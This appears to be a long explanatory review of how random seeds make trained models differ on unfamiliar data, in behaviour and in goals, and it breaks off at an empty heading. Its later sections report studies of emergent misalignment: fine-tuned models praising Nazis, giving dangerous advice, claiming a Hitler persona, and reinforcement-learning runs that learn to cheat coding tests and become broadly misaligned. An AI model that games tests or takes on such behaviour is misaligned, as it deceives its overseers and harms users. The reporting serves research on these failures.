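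Among 20 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, similarity scores varied mainly in ways related to stereotypes. Models at one extreme treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as contradictory, while models at the other extreme did not. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to the variation.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the HANS experiment with 100 models and again found a wide spread of scores. They added other stress tests of language inference, such as spelling errors and numerical reasoning. A model's score on one test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless the two tests targeted the same weakness. A developer who picks the run with the best score on one stress test therefore has little reason to expect it to do well on the rest.

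### Runs that split into two groups

In some experiments the scores fall into two groups, with few runs in between. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. They used four kinds of object: random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real things. They trained each model on one kind and used the other three as unfamiliar data.

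The best recipe was to fine-tune an image transformer on squiggles. Four of its five runs reached nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, and the fifth did far worse on all three. With a different architecture and handwritten characters, three of five runs scored above 80% and the other two scored well below that. The main results give the median of five runs, so they don't show such failures.

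Tartaglini and colleagues say that the order of the training data was the only source of randomness, because every run began with the same pretrained weights. If so, data order alone determined whether a model learned a general idea of sameness. But they also added a new output layer, and any randomness in its starting weights would be a second source. One of the five runs failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

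Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split with far more runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that added the longer numbers well and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing accuracy score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method did not create it.

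When runs differ widely on unfamiliar data, their average score can be misleading. If half the runs score 95% and half score 5%, the average is 50%, but no run scored near that. A single run can also mislead, because it could come from either group.

### Certified robustness

Other unfamiliar inputs are ordinary images with small changes, perhaps from a faulty sensor or from someone trying to fool the network. A program called a verifier can sometimes prove, without testing each change separately, that the network will give an image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. The network's certified robustness is the share of test images with such a proof.

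Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around an average of 54.3%. The most and least robust networks were 83 points apart.

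They tested only 100 images per network, but if the results on each image were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most five points. They also repeated Jordan's comparison of two halves of the test images. The networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher at every value of ε tested, whereas Jordan had found almost no correlation for the ordinary accuracy of fully trained networks. A digit network with high certified robustness on one set of images is therefore likely to have it on another.

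The result was weaker for networks that detect frost in images of Mars. At five of six values of ε, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than chance could produce. At the sixth it was 11.8. Correlations between the two halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, but these figures are rough because there were only ten networks.

Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which partly explains why accuracy varied so little. It also means that training length could differ between runs. The verifier had a five-minute limit per image, so an image without a proof may still have no harmful change. Even so, a spread this large makes it hard to compare methods using one run each. Le and Cao list 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals.

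### Do the test sets exaggerate the differences?

A small test set does not explain the main BERT result. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If errors were independent, chance alone could produce that spread only on a test with about 0.19 × 0.81 / 0.17² ≈ 5 pairs, and HANS has far more. This calculation does not address the objections that stress tests are repetitive or designed to make models fail.

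Repetition within a test set is a more serious problem. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several language models ten times each. After adjusting for test-set size, they found that the spread between runs was up to 27 times as large on some stress tests as on MNLI. They split the variance much as Jordan later did, and on the unstable tests most of it came from examples whose errors occur together. HANS, one of these tests, contains many sentences with the same structure, so a model that gets one wrong tends to get the others wrong too.

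As in Jordan's analysis, such joint errors indicate that the BERT models really do differ on sentences of this type. But the thousand test sentences share one structure and so test the same narrow skill, which means that a difference of 66 points does not imply an equally large difference in grasp of English grammar. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance and building more varied test sets.

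Averaging scores over several datasets reduces the spread between seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity, in this case to estimate how uncertain its answers are. It reports that the standard deviation of one probe's score across five seeds fell from 0.10 on a single unfamiliar dataset to 0.05 when the score was averaged over three. If the differences between seeds were independent across datasets, averaging would reduce it by a similar amount, to about 0.06. The average is a steadier overall score, but it can hide a serious weakness on one dataset.

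The size of the differences also depends on the test. HANS tests for shortcuts that its designers expected models to learn, and the 0% to 66% range comes from one of its 30 types of sentence pair. Changing only the source of the text has much less effect. Zhou and colleagues found that scores stayed stable on MNLI pairs from genres absent from the training data. Large differences are most likely when rules that gave the same answers in training give different answers on the test.

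Another objection is that some runs never settle on a rule, so part of the difference between two finished models may depend on exactly when training stopped. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning could change dramatically from one checkpoint to the next, while accuracy on MNLI barely moved. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) similarly reports that when small models learned English grammar, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between rules even though their ordinary accuracy was stable.

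### Current models

The experiments with dozens or hundreds of runs use small or older models. No published experiment appears to have retrained a current frontier model dozens of times and compared the copies on unfamiliar data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning a large model is expensive.

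Recent studies usually use three runs. *Sherpa* (2026) trained a language model to teach other models and measured how well its students did afterwards. Across three seeds, the students averaged 72.2% on familiar kinds of task, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and 64.4% on unfamiliar kinds, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The larger spread on unfamiliar tasks fits the earlier results, but a standard deviation from three runs is uncertain by about half its value, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

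*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any tested change to the data or recipe. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words.

### Better data, larger models and stronger biases

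To make runs more alike, McCoy and colleagues suggest using training data that covers more of the relevant cases, or a model with a stronger built-in bias toward particular solutions. Developers might also hope that larger models would solve the problem.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fewer runs failed when the training data included more exam questions or the model was larger. They took pretrained models from the Qwen family, replaced the final layers with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly ever gave a valid answer, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. When the share rose above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the level of guessing or better. With a model of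 1.5 billion weights, all runs reached that level at 10%.

Size had a different effect when the training data fitted two rules. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim does bark" into "Does the dog that can swim bark?" by moving the main auxiliary verb. A model that always moves the first auxiliary would produce "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences in the data could favour one or the other.

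Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. More runs learned the correct rule when more of the relevant training sentences had a structure that favours it, but some runs still learned the wrong rule even when all of them did.

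Other comparisons also show no simple relationship between model size and variation. In the photograph experiments, BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. Zhou and colleagues compared base and large versions of three language models on HANS, measuring the spread relative to MNLI. The large version varied more for two models and less for the third.

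Tartaglini and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar objects depended heavily on the choice of training objects. Image transformers fine-tuned on squiggles, which have no colour or texture to compare, averaged 98%. Those fine-tuned on coloured shapes averaged 69% and those fine-tuned on photographs averaged 73%, though both were nearly perfect on new objects of the kind they had trained on. These averages use the median run, so they don't reflect the one squiggle run out of five that failed.

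Evidence on built-in preferences is limited. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared ordinary networks with networks whose design guarantees that they treat rotated inputs consistently. Five networks of each kind controlled a simulated block-pushing task. At angles absent from training, the ordinary networks' average error rose by 9.6 degrees (standard deviation across seeds 4.0), while the symmetric networks' average error fell by 1.0 degrees (standard deviation 1.6). The symmetric networks' total error at the new angles was also much lower, at 10.0 degrees compared with 23.2, but it varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.9 compared with 1.6.

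## Language models pretrained from several seeds

To measure how much chance in pretraining affects a language model, researchers have to repeat the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports about 1,136 GPU-hours for one modest run, which trained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens. Most of the evidence therefore comes from four sets of repeated runs, three of which anyone can download.

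### Four sets of repeated runs

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT-Base with different starting weights and orders of the training examples. They also released the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of findings based on a limited number of pretraining seeds. The models are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas current language models predict the next word from the text before it. Also in 2021, the Mistral research project released ten runs of GPT-2, an early next-word model.

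In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and changing only the seed for the starting weights. They did not release the models, so outsiders can't test them on other questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues used smaller models, and more of them. Their PolyPythias consist of 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes, including one older run per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text.

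| Set | Size of model | Runs | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | Final models, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for five runs |
| GPT-2 runs | 124 and 355 million weights | 10 | 600 per run |
| Llama-2-style runs | 7 billion weights | 10 | 21 per run, unreleased |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights | 50 | 154 per run |

The many checkpoints of the PolyPythias let researchers follow a skill through training and, in other work, compare individual neurons and features between seeds.

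### Similar scores and different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of multiple-choice and word-prediction questions. At each size, the ten runs had similar accuracy, with two exceptions among the largest models. Larger models scored higher, except on four difficult sets where every model did about as well as guessing.

The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Cohen's κ measures this agreement after allowing for chance:

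κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each question has four options and both models choose every option equally often. Then pₑ is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions, halfway between 25% and 100%, and disagree on the other 37.5%.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the seed 0 run. Agreement peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers, not because they already knew the same things.

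A κ of 0.5 still implies a good deal of shared learning. If two models each answered a random half of the questions correctly and spread their errors evenly among the wrong answers, they would agree on a third of the questions, and κ would be only 0.11.

The runs also learned on a similar schedule. Little changed in the first 1,000 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, information about grammar and meaning became easy to read from the models' internal activity, and accuracy began to rise. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, each model's answers increasingly matched those of its last checkpoint. The smallest models also lost some accuracy during this period, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the models' limited capacity.

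Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but they attribute the variation to unreliable tests, some of which have few items. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of BERT differed in their gender shortcuts.

### Two runs with loss spikes

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. Both ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations below the average for their size on at least one test. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

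To see when these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues calculated summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. Those with 160 million weights, for example, changed state at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1,600 steps. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later fell back to earlier states.

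The two bad runs left the normal sequence long before their test scores dropped. In practice, this did not help with stopping bad runs early, because reliably predicting a run's final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The prediction is also based on only ten runs, so it mainly separates the two bad runs from the eight good ones.

Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. The experiment also can't show what caused the failures, because each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. Training one model with seed 3's starting weights and a normal run's data order, and another with the reverse, would begin to separate the two effects.

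### Four phases of agreement

κ records only which answer a model chooses. If one model gives a word a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, both choose it and κ counts them as agreeing. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore compared the full probability distributions of PolyPythias models. For a context c, meaning the text so far, they define convergence as

conv(c) = −E[KL(p_θ(· | c) ‖ p_θ′(· | c))]

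where θ and θ′ are two models with different seeds, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, and E is the average over pairs of models. They then average over contexts. The value is zero if all seeds give identical predictions, and more negative the further apart they are.

Agreement did not simply increase during training. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
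|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Every word gets almost the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Common words get higher probabilities, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Context begins to matter |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly in the larger models | Models make better use of distant context |

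The third phase is surprising because the models grew further apart while their loss kept falling, which means they were all getting closer to the true distribution of text.

Models that learn the same things in a different order can diverge and then reconverge, as a small example shows. Suppose a language has two equally common contexts, one always followed by the word *x* and the other always followed by the word *y*. Two models that have learned only word frequencies give each word 50% in both contexts. Their loss is 1 bit per word, and the divergence between them is zero. Now one model learns the first context and gives *x* 99% there, while the other learns the second context and gives *y* 99% there. Each model's loss falls to about 0.51 bits, but the average divergence between them rises to about 1.62 bits. Once both models have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.01 bits and the divergence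 is zero again.

Among the real models, larger ones reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged at all, and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Reconvergence began at the same time as the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

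Models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions for common words and for function words, such as "the" and "of". Their predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives remained further apart, and for rare words the finished models differed more than they had before training. Function words are usually common too, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported an effect of each. A single run therefore gives better evidence about how its training recipe handles ordinary grammar than about how it handles uncommon names.

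The evidence covers only English, five of the ten seeds and 4,662 tokens. The step size was also rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also saw the last two phases in MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints are too sparse to show the others. One of their five seeds was seed 3, whose 410-million-weight run had a loss spike, and four of the ten pairs of models that size include this run. The spike would probably make these models, the largest, look less alike than normal runs, so it is unlikely to explain why they reconverged best.

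### How large is the gap between seeds?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared the differences between seeds with other differences between models. They left out seeds 3 and 4 and measured the divergence between the remaining models on 10,000 texts. Fully trained 410-million-weight models with different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, while models of different sizes from the same family differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte.

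In other collections of models, fine-tuning changed predictions by a median of 0.40 bits per byte, and storing each weight in 8 bits changed them by 0.44. A new seed therefore seems to affect predictions less than many changes that developers routinely make. But these figures are averages over ordinary text, which can be small even when two models differ greatly on a narrow skill.

The measurements also help answer the objection that two runs may differ only because of when training stopped. Late in training, checkpoints of the same run 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. At 410 million weights, the divergence between two late checkpoints grew roughly with the 0.15th power of the number of steps between them, so a gap ten times as long increased it by only about 40%, although the weights kept drifting much faster. Most of the difference between seeds at this size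 is therefore probably lasting.

### Skills that appear in some runs

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. Some think that a model must reach a certain size before it can learn such an ability. Others think that the jump is usually an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and disappears with a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs can split into a group that has a skill and a group that lacks it. They propose instead that a larger model may simply be more likely to be in the first group.

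Take a skill on which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%, and suppose that the share of successful runs rises steadily with size:

| Relative size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful runs | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score | 14% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| Researcher A, one run per size | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
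| Researcher B, one run per size | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Both researchers see a sudden jump, even though the odds don't jump at any size. Researcher A would conclude that the skill requires a model of size 4, and researcher B, size 16. With these odds, about 55% of researchers who trained one model per size would see a single clean jump. Nearly all the others would see scores that rise and then fall again.

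Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because the starting weights it gives a small model have no meaningful relation to those it gives a large one. Zhao and colleagues trained models from 250 seeds at each size on a counting task, with the same data and settings. As size increased, performance jumped most sharply with seed 93 and followed the straightest line with seed 205.

Their addition experiments showed the same pattern as the table. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly changed gradually. The theory of a minimum size was also partly right. Models with a single layer, however wide, never learned to add longer numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers, but success became the most common outcome only at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size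 would therefore probably have overestimated the minimum.

The split also appeared in the language models that Zhao and colleagues partly reset and retrained on news text and exam questions. Across 80 runs of the smaller model, the losses on exam questions formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of overall training loss had one smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only that loss could not have told that some runs lacked the skill.

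The evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks and from partly reset copies of pretrained models, so it is unclear how often complete pretraining runs would split in this way.

### Learning where to look

The PolyPythias allow a test on complete pretraining runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the checkpoints of all ten seeds at each model size to find when a skill first appeared. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and must predict 9.

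Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but at 160 and 410 million weights, all ten did. The step at which the skill appeared still varied between seeds, although it came earlier on average in larger models. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues trace the jump to changes in attention. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier words that determine which ones the model draws on at each point. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous word and others on the place in the first sequence to copy from.

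To test whether this change mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced only the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, and several heads had to change together. They found similar results for other tasks, including one in which the model must work out who receives something in a sentence.

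The other parts of the model were therefore nearly ready before the skill appeared. This does not explain why the patterns formed earlier in one run than in another. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads for their effect on the right answer, so a large combined effect is less surprising than it would be for heads chosen in advance.

An artificial task shows why such patterns are hard to learn gradually. A small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. A model that attends to only two of the correct bits does no better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. The loss therefore provides little guidance until the model attends to all three. The model learned the rules for individual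 output bits in separate jumps, and different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the model towards the correct positions, the jumps disappeared and it learned almost at once.

This account fits skills that reduce errors on the training data. A run that lacks the repetition skill makes avoidable errors on its own training text, so longer training may give it the skill. But in Zhao and colleagues' models that turn statements into questions, both rules fit every question in the training data, so further training is much less likely to correct a run that has learned the wrong rule. Two runs that score differently on a test may therefore differ in how far they have progressed or in which solution they have learned, and a score at the end of training can't distinguish these cases.

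### Three billion weights and beyond

Recent checks on larger models use few seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* tested a short warm-up on artificial data by training models of 3 billion weights with and without it, using three seeds. The warm-up raised the average score on general tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so this benefit hardly depended on the seed. Its effect on recalling a list of words from earlier in the text varied more, with an improvement in two of the three seeds. All other comparisons, including those at 7 billion weights, used one run per condition.

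Some apparent seed effects may also come from the choice of checkpoint. In six of 12 comparisons the paper made across different sizes and datasets, the warm-up's effect on a grammar test had opposite signs at the last checkpoint and when averaged over the second half of training. On general tasks, the sign changed in none of the 12.

The ten 7-billion-weight runs by Madaan and colleagues appear to be the largest published set of repeated pretraining runs, though developers may have done larger ones without reporting them. Each run used 210 billion tokens, which is short by current standards, since pretraining now often uses tens of trillions. If GPU time grows in proportion to weights and tokens, repeating the whole set on the hardware of the 3-billion-weight study would take about 265,000 GPU-hours. All ten runs used the same data order, so they may miss some of the variation that a full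 change of seed would produce.

Van der Wal and colleagues are fairly optimistic about extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones. Their measures of the models' internal representations followed nearly the same course at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But loss spikes occurred only at the largest size, so an experimenter who stopped at 160 million weights would have seen none in 40 runs.

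Larger models tend to agree more across seeds, which is encouraging for skills they learn easily but a weaker guide to skills only just within their reach. If Zhao and colleagues are right, each increase in size makes some skills reliable and brings harder ones to the point where some runs learn them and others don't. Very large models trained with the same recipe could then handle grammar in much the same way whatever the seed, while their newest abilities still depended on it. The existing sets of models are too small to rule this out for uncommon outcomes.

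## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning: differences in goals and misbehaviour

Changing the seed can change a model's goals as well as its performance, as it did with the maze agents, some of which went to the gem and others to the line. The seed may also affect the goals of language models, because their training usually ends with fine-tuning or with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If that stage produces a model that lies or cheats, its developer needs to know whether the training recipe or the particular run is responsible.

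### Why reinforcement learning can amplify small differences

In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine the data it learns from next, so an early accident can reinforce itself.

Suppose a program chooses between strategies A and B, which both always earn the reward. It starts with a weight of 1 on each, chooses in proportion to the weights, and adds 1 to the weight of whichever it chose. If it chooses A first, its chance of choosing A again is 2/3. Over many rounds, the share of A settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A program that learned from a fixed set of examples, half A and half B, would end up near 50% every time.

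Many current language models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers score the same, nothing changes, so A and B would not diverge in this way. Runs can still differ because chance affects when they discover a strategy that works. If only 1% of a model's answers use such a strategy, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Once a run has raised the rate to 10%, the probability is 57%. A run that finds the strategy early gets many more chances to learn from it, while another may finish training without it.

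Researchers knew about this instability before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

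### How much test scores vary

Recent measurements on language models show smaller differences between seeds. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen, in three reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts each run used, their order, and the random sampling of the model's answers during training. The largest accuracy gap between runs was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points across three tests.

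Other studies with three seeds found similar stability. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for GRPO on the average of six mathematics tests. For coding, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion. *DAGent* (2026), which trained models to do online research, had standard deviations below 1.6 points.

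One likely reason is that these runs all start from a capable model that already solves many of the problems, so success depends less on finding a solution by chance. Like the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, they also exclude variation from pretraining.

Other properties can vary more between runs than average accuracy does. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-weight model had an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the standard deviation of their answer length was 12% of the average length. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across three seeds, the share of problems solved on a single attempt ranged from 7.6% to 8.7%, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%.

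That paper's new method beat GRPO on the 256-attempt measure with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. On single attempts, it did slightly worse than GRPO with two of the seeds and better only with seed 42, the one used in the main experiment. A reader who saw only that run would have credited the method with a full-point improvement.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek fine-tuning study, had two runs near 76% and one at 68.7%. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, a reported standard deviation of 0.5 points would have an interval from about 0.3 to 3.1. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful if one of the three runs occasionally fails.

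### Seeds that change only the test

Some of the most widely discussed "seed variance" in this field comes from sampling a finished model's answers, not from retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same mathematics tests on nine finished models with 20 random seeds. The seed affected only the sampling, yet they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

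They then re-tested published models under the same conditions. A small DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on that AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten repeats. Other groups had trained this model further with reinforcement learning, but most of their versions were not significantly better. One exception, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and also improved on other tests. Reinforcement learning often clearly improved models that had no previous reasoning training.

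Averaging ten repeats reduces the sampling error from 4.8 points to about 1.5, but only retraining would reveal the variation between runs.

### Narrow training that spreads

Models that differ little in accuracy can still differ greatly in conduct. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by training language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

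In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested when this behaviour appears. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Across seven seeds, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the questions resembled the training data, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Seven control models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of question. GPT-4o barely showed the effect when trained on the same data as the insecure-code models, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

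Individual runs also differed in an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler in some contexts. The researchers tried to contain the persona with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the unwanted behaviour as expected, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Models trained without this instruction claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name.

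Of ten protected models, four never made the claim without the instruction, three made it in at most 1% of answers, and one failed so badly that the researchers excluded it from further analysis. With the exact training instruction, the remaining models made the claim almost every time. With a different instruction that shared a few words with it, some models never made the claim and others made it in up to 90% of answers. Each figure comes from 1,000 answers, so the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between models.

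The runs therefore agreed closely in the context they had trained on and diverged in a similar one, like the BERT models that agreed on ordinary sentence pairs. The results also depended on the inoculation instruction. When the researchers used a different one, every run suppressed the persona unless the test instruction was very close to the one used in training.

### Runs that learn to cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. In a 2016 example, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. A language model can likewise learn to pass a program's tests without writing a program that works.

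In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied whether such cheating leads to emergent misalignment. They used GRPO to train a 70-billion-weight model on coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was rewarded. Runs that learned to cheat eventually did so on nearly every problem, and as their cheating increased, so did their misalignment in unrelated scenarios. Misalignment did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

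Jose and Stastny averaged these two groups separately. This is a sensible way to study the effects of cheating, but it does not show how often the training recipe produces a misaligned model, because that also depends on how often the model learns to cheat.

They then tried to prevent this misalignment by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned, but its later cheating led to even more misalignment. Four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

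### The run as the unit

To judge whether this difference could be due to chance, Jose and Stastny reduced each run to one score and used a permutation test. If the documents had no effect, every way of splitting the nine scores into a group of four and a group of five would be equally likely. There are 126 such splits, and only the actual one gave a difference in means this large in either direction, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

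The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be, whatever the size of the effect:

| Runs in the two conditions | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With groups of equal size, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible p-value with five runs per method is 2/252. With three runs per method, the usual number in the studies of test scores above, this test cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Pairing the runs by seed does not help, because three differences in the same direction arise by chance a quarter of the time. Other tests can give smaller p-values, but only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

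The document result weakened slightly when Jose and Stastny removed one scenario, in which the document-trained model had behaved badly before reinforcement learning. The p-value rose to 0.016, or two splits out of 126. A larger limitation is that the four runs appear to share one document-trained model. If so, the test shows that reinforcement learning affects these two starting models differently, but not that a second model trained on the same documents would behave like the first.

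### Why more answers do not replace more runs

Suppose an experimenter trains R models and collects m answers from each. The variance of the overall average is roughly

σ²(run)/R + σ²(answer)/(Rm)

where σ²(run) is the variance between the models' true rates and σ²(answer) is the average variance between answers from one model. More answers shrink only the second term.

If half of all runs show a behaviour in 90% of their answers and the other half never show it, the recipe's average rate is 45% and the standard deviation between runs is also 45 points. An experimenter who takes 1,000 answers from one model will get a figure close to either 0% or 90%, with an apparent error of at most one point, even though the figure is about 45 points from the recipe's average. Taking 100 answers from each of ten models instead reduces the true error to about 14 points.

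Pooling answers can therefore make very few runs look like strong evidence. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compared two ways of training a model that answers questions about images, using two seeds for each. The new method was ahead by 1.0 point with one seed and 0.7 with the other. Pooling 21,342 records of individual questions gave a p-value of 0.00027. The paper cautions that two seeds give only an indication of the variance. The small p-value is good evidence that these particular models differ, but weak evidence about how models trained with other seeds would compare.

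### A large average with a larger spread

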